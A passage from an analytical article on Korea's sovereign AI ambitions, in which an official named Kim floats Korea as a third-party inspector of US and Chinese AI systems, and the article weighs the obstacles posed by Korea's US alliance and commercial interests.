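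A Korean model could still help evaluators without being the best in the world, as long as it is good enough for serious tests. Evaluators can learn a lot from a system whose training data and internal workings are fully open to them, and Korean developers are far more likely than OpenAI or Google to allow that access. This is a decent safety argument for sovereign AI, and building such a model would cost much less than trying to be among the top three.

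Kim also has a more ambitious role in mind for Korea. The United States and China will not readily let each other inspect their most important systems, so a third country might inspect them for both. He told ZDNet Korea that Korea would step forward if the need arose, but called this only a hope for now. He can also imagine an international regime for AI like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 2026 he discussed evaluation with the British officials who coordinate the institutes' network, and said that Korea would gladly take part if the institutes did the work jointly. In September OpenAI proposed that the network share results and develop common standards. By then the United States and China had begun to talk. The United States had proposed that each country notify the other of serious AI accidents, which would still leave nobody to verify the reports, and China had not yet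 stated a concrete position.

Korea would find it difficult to act as the neutral party. It is a military ally of the United States, so China would have good reason to fear that anything Korean inspectors learned would reach the US government. Korea also wants to sell an alternative to American and Chinese models, so both countries would be opening their systems to a competitor. Kim told the British that Korea would gladly take part in joint work by several institutes. This would ease concerns about competition more than concerns about Korea's alliance, because most of the network's founding members are also American allies.
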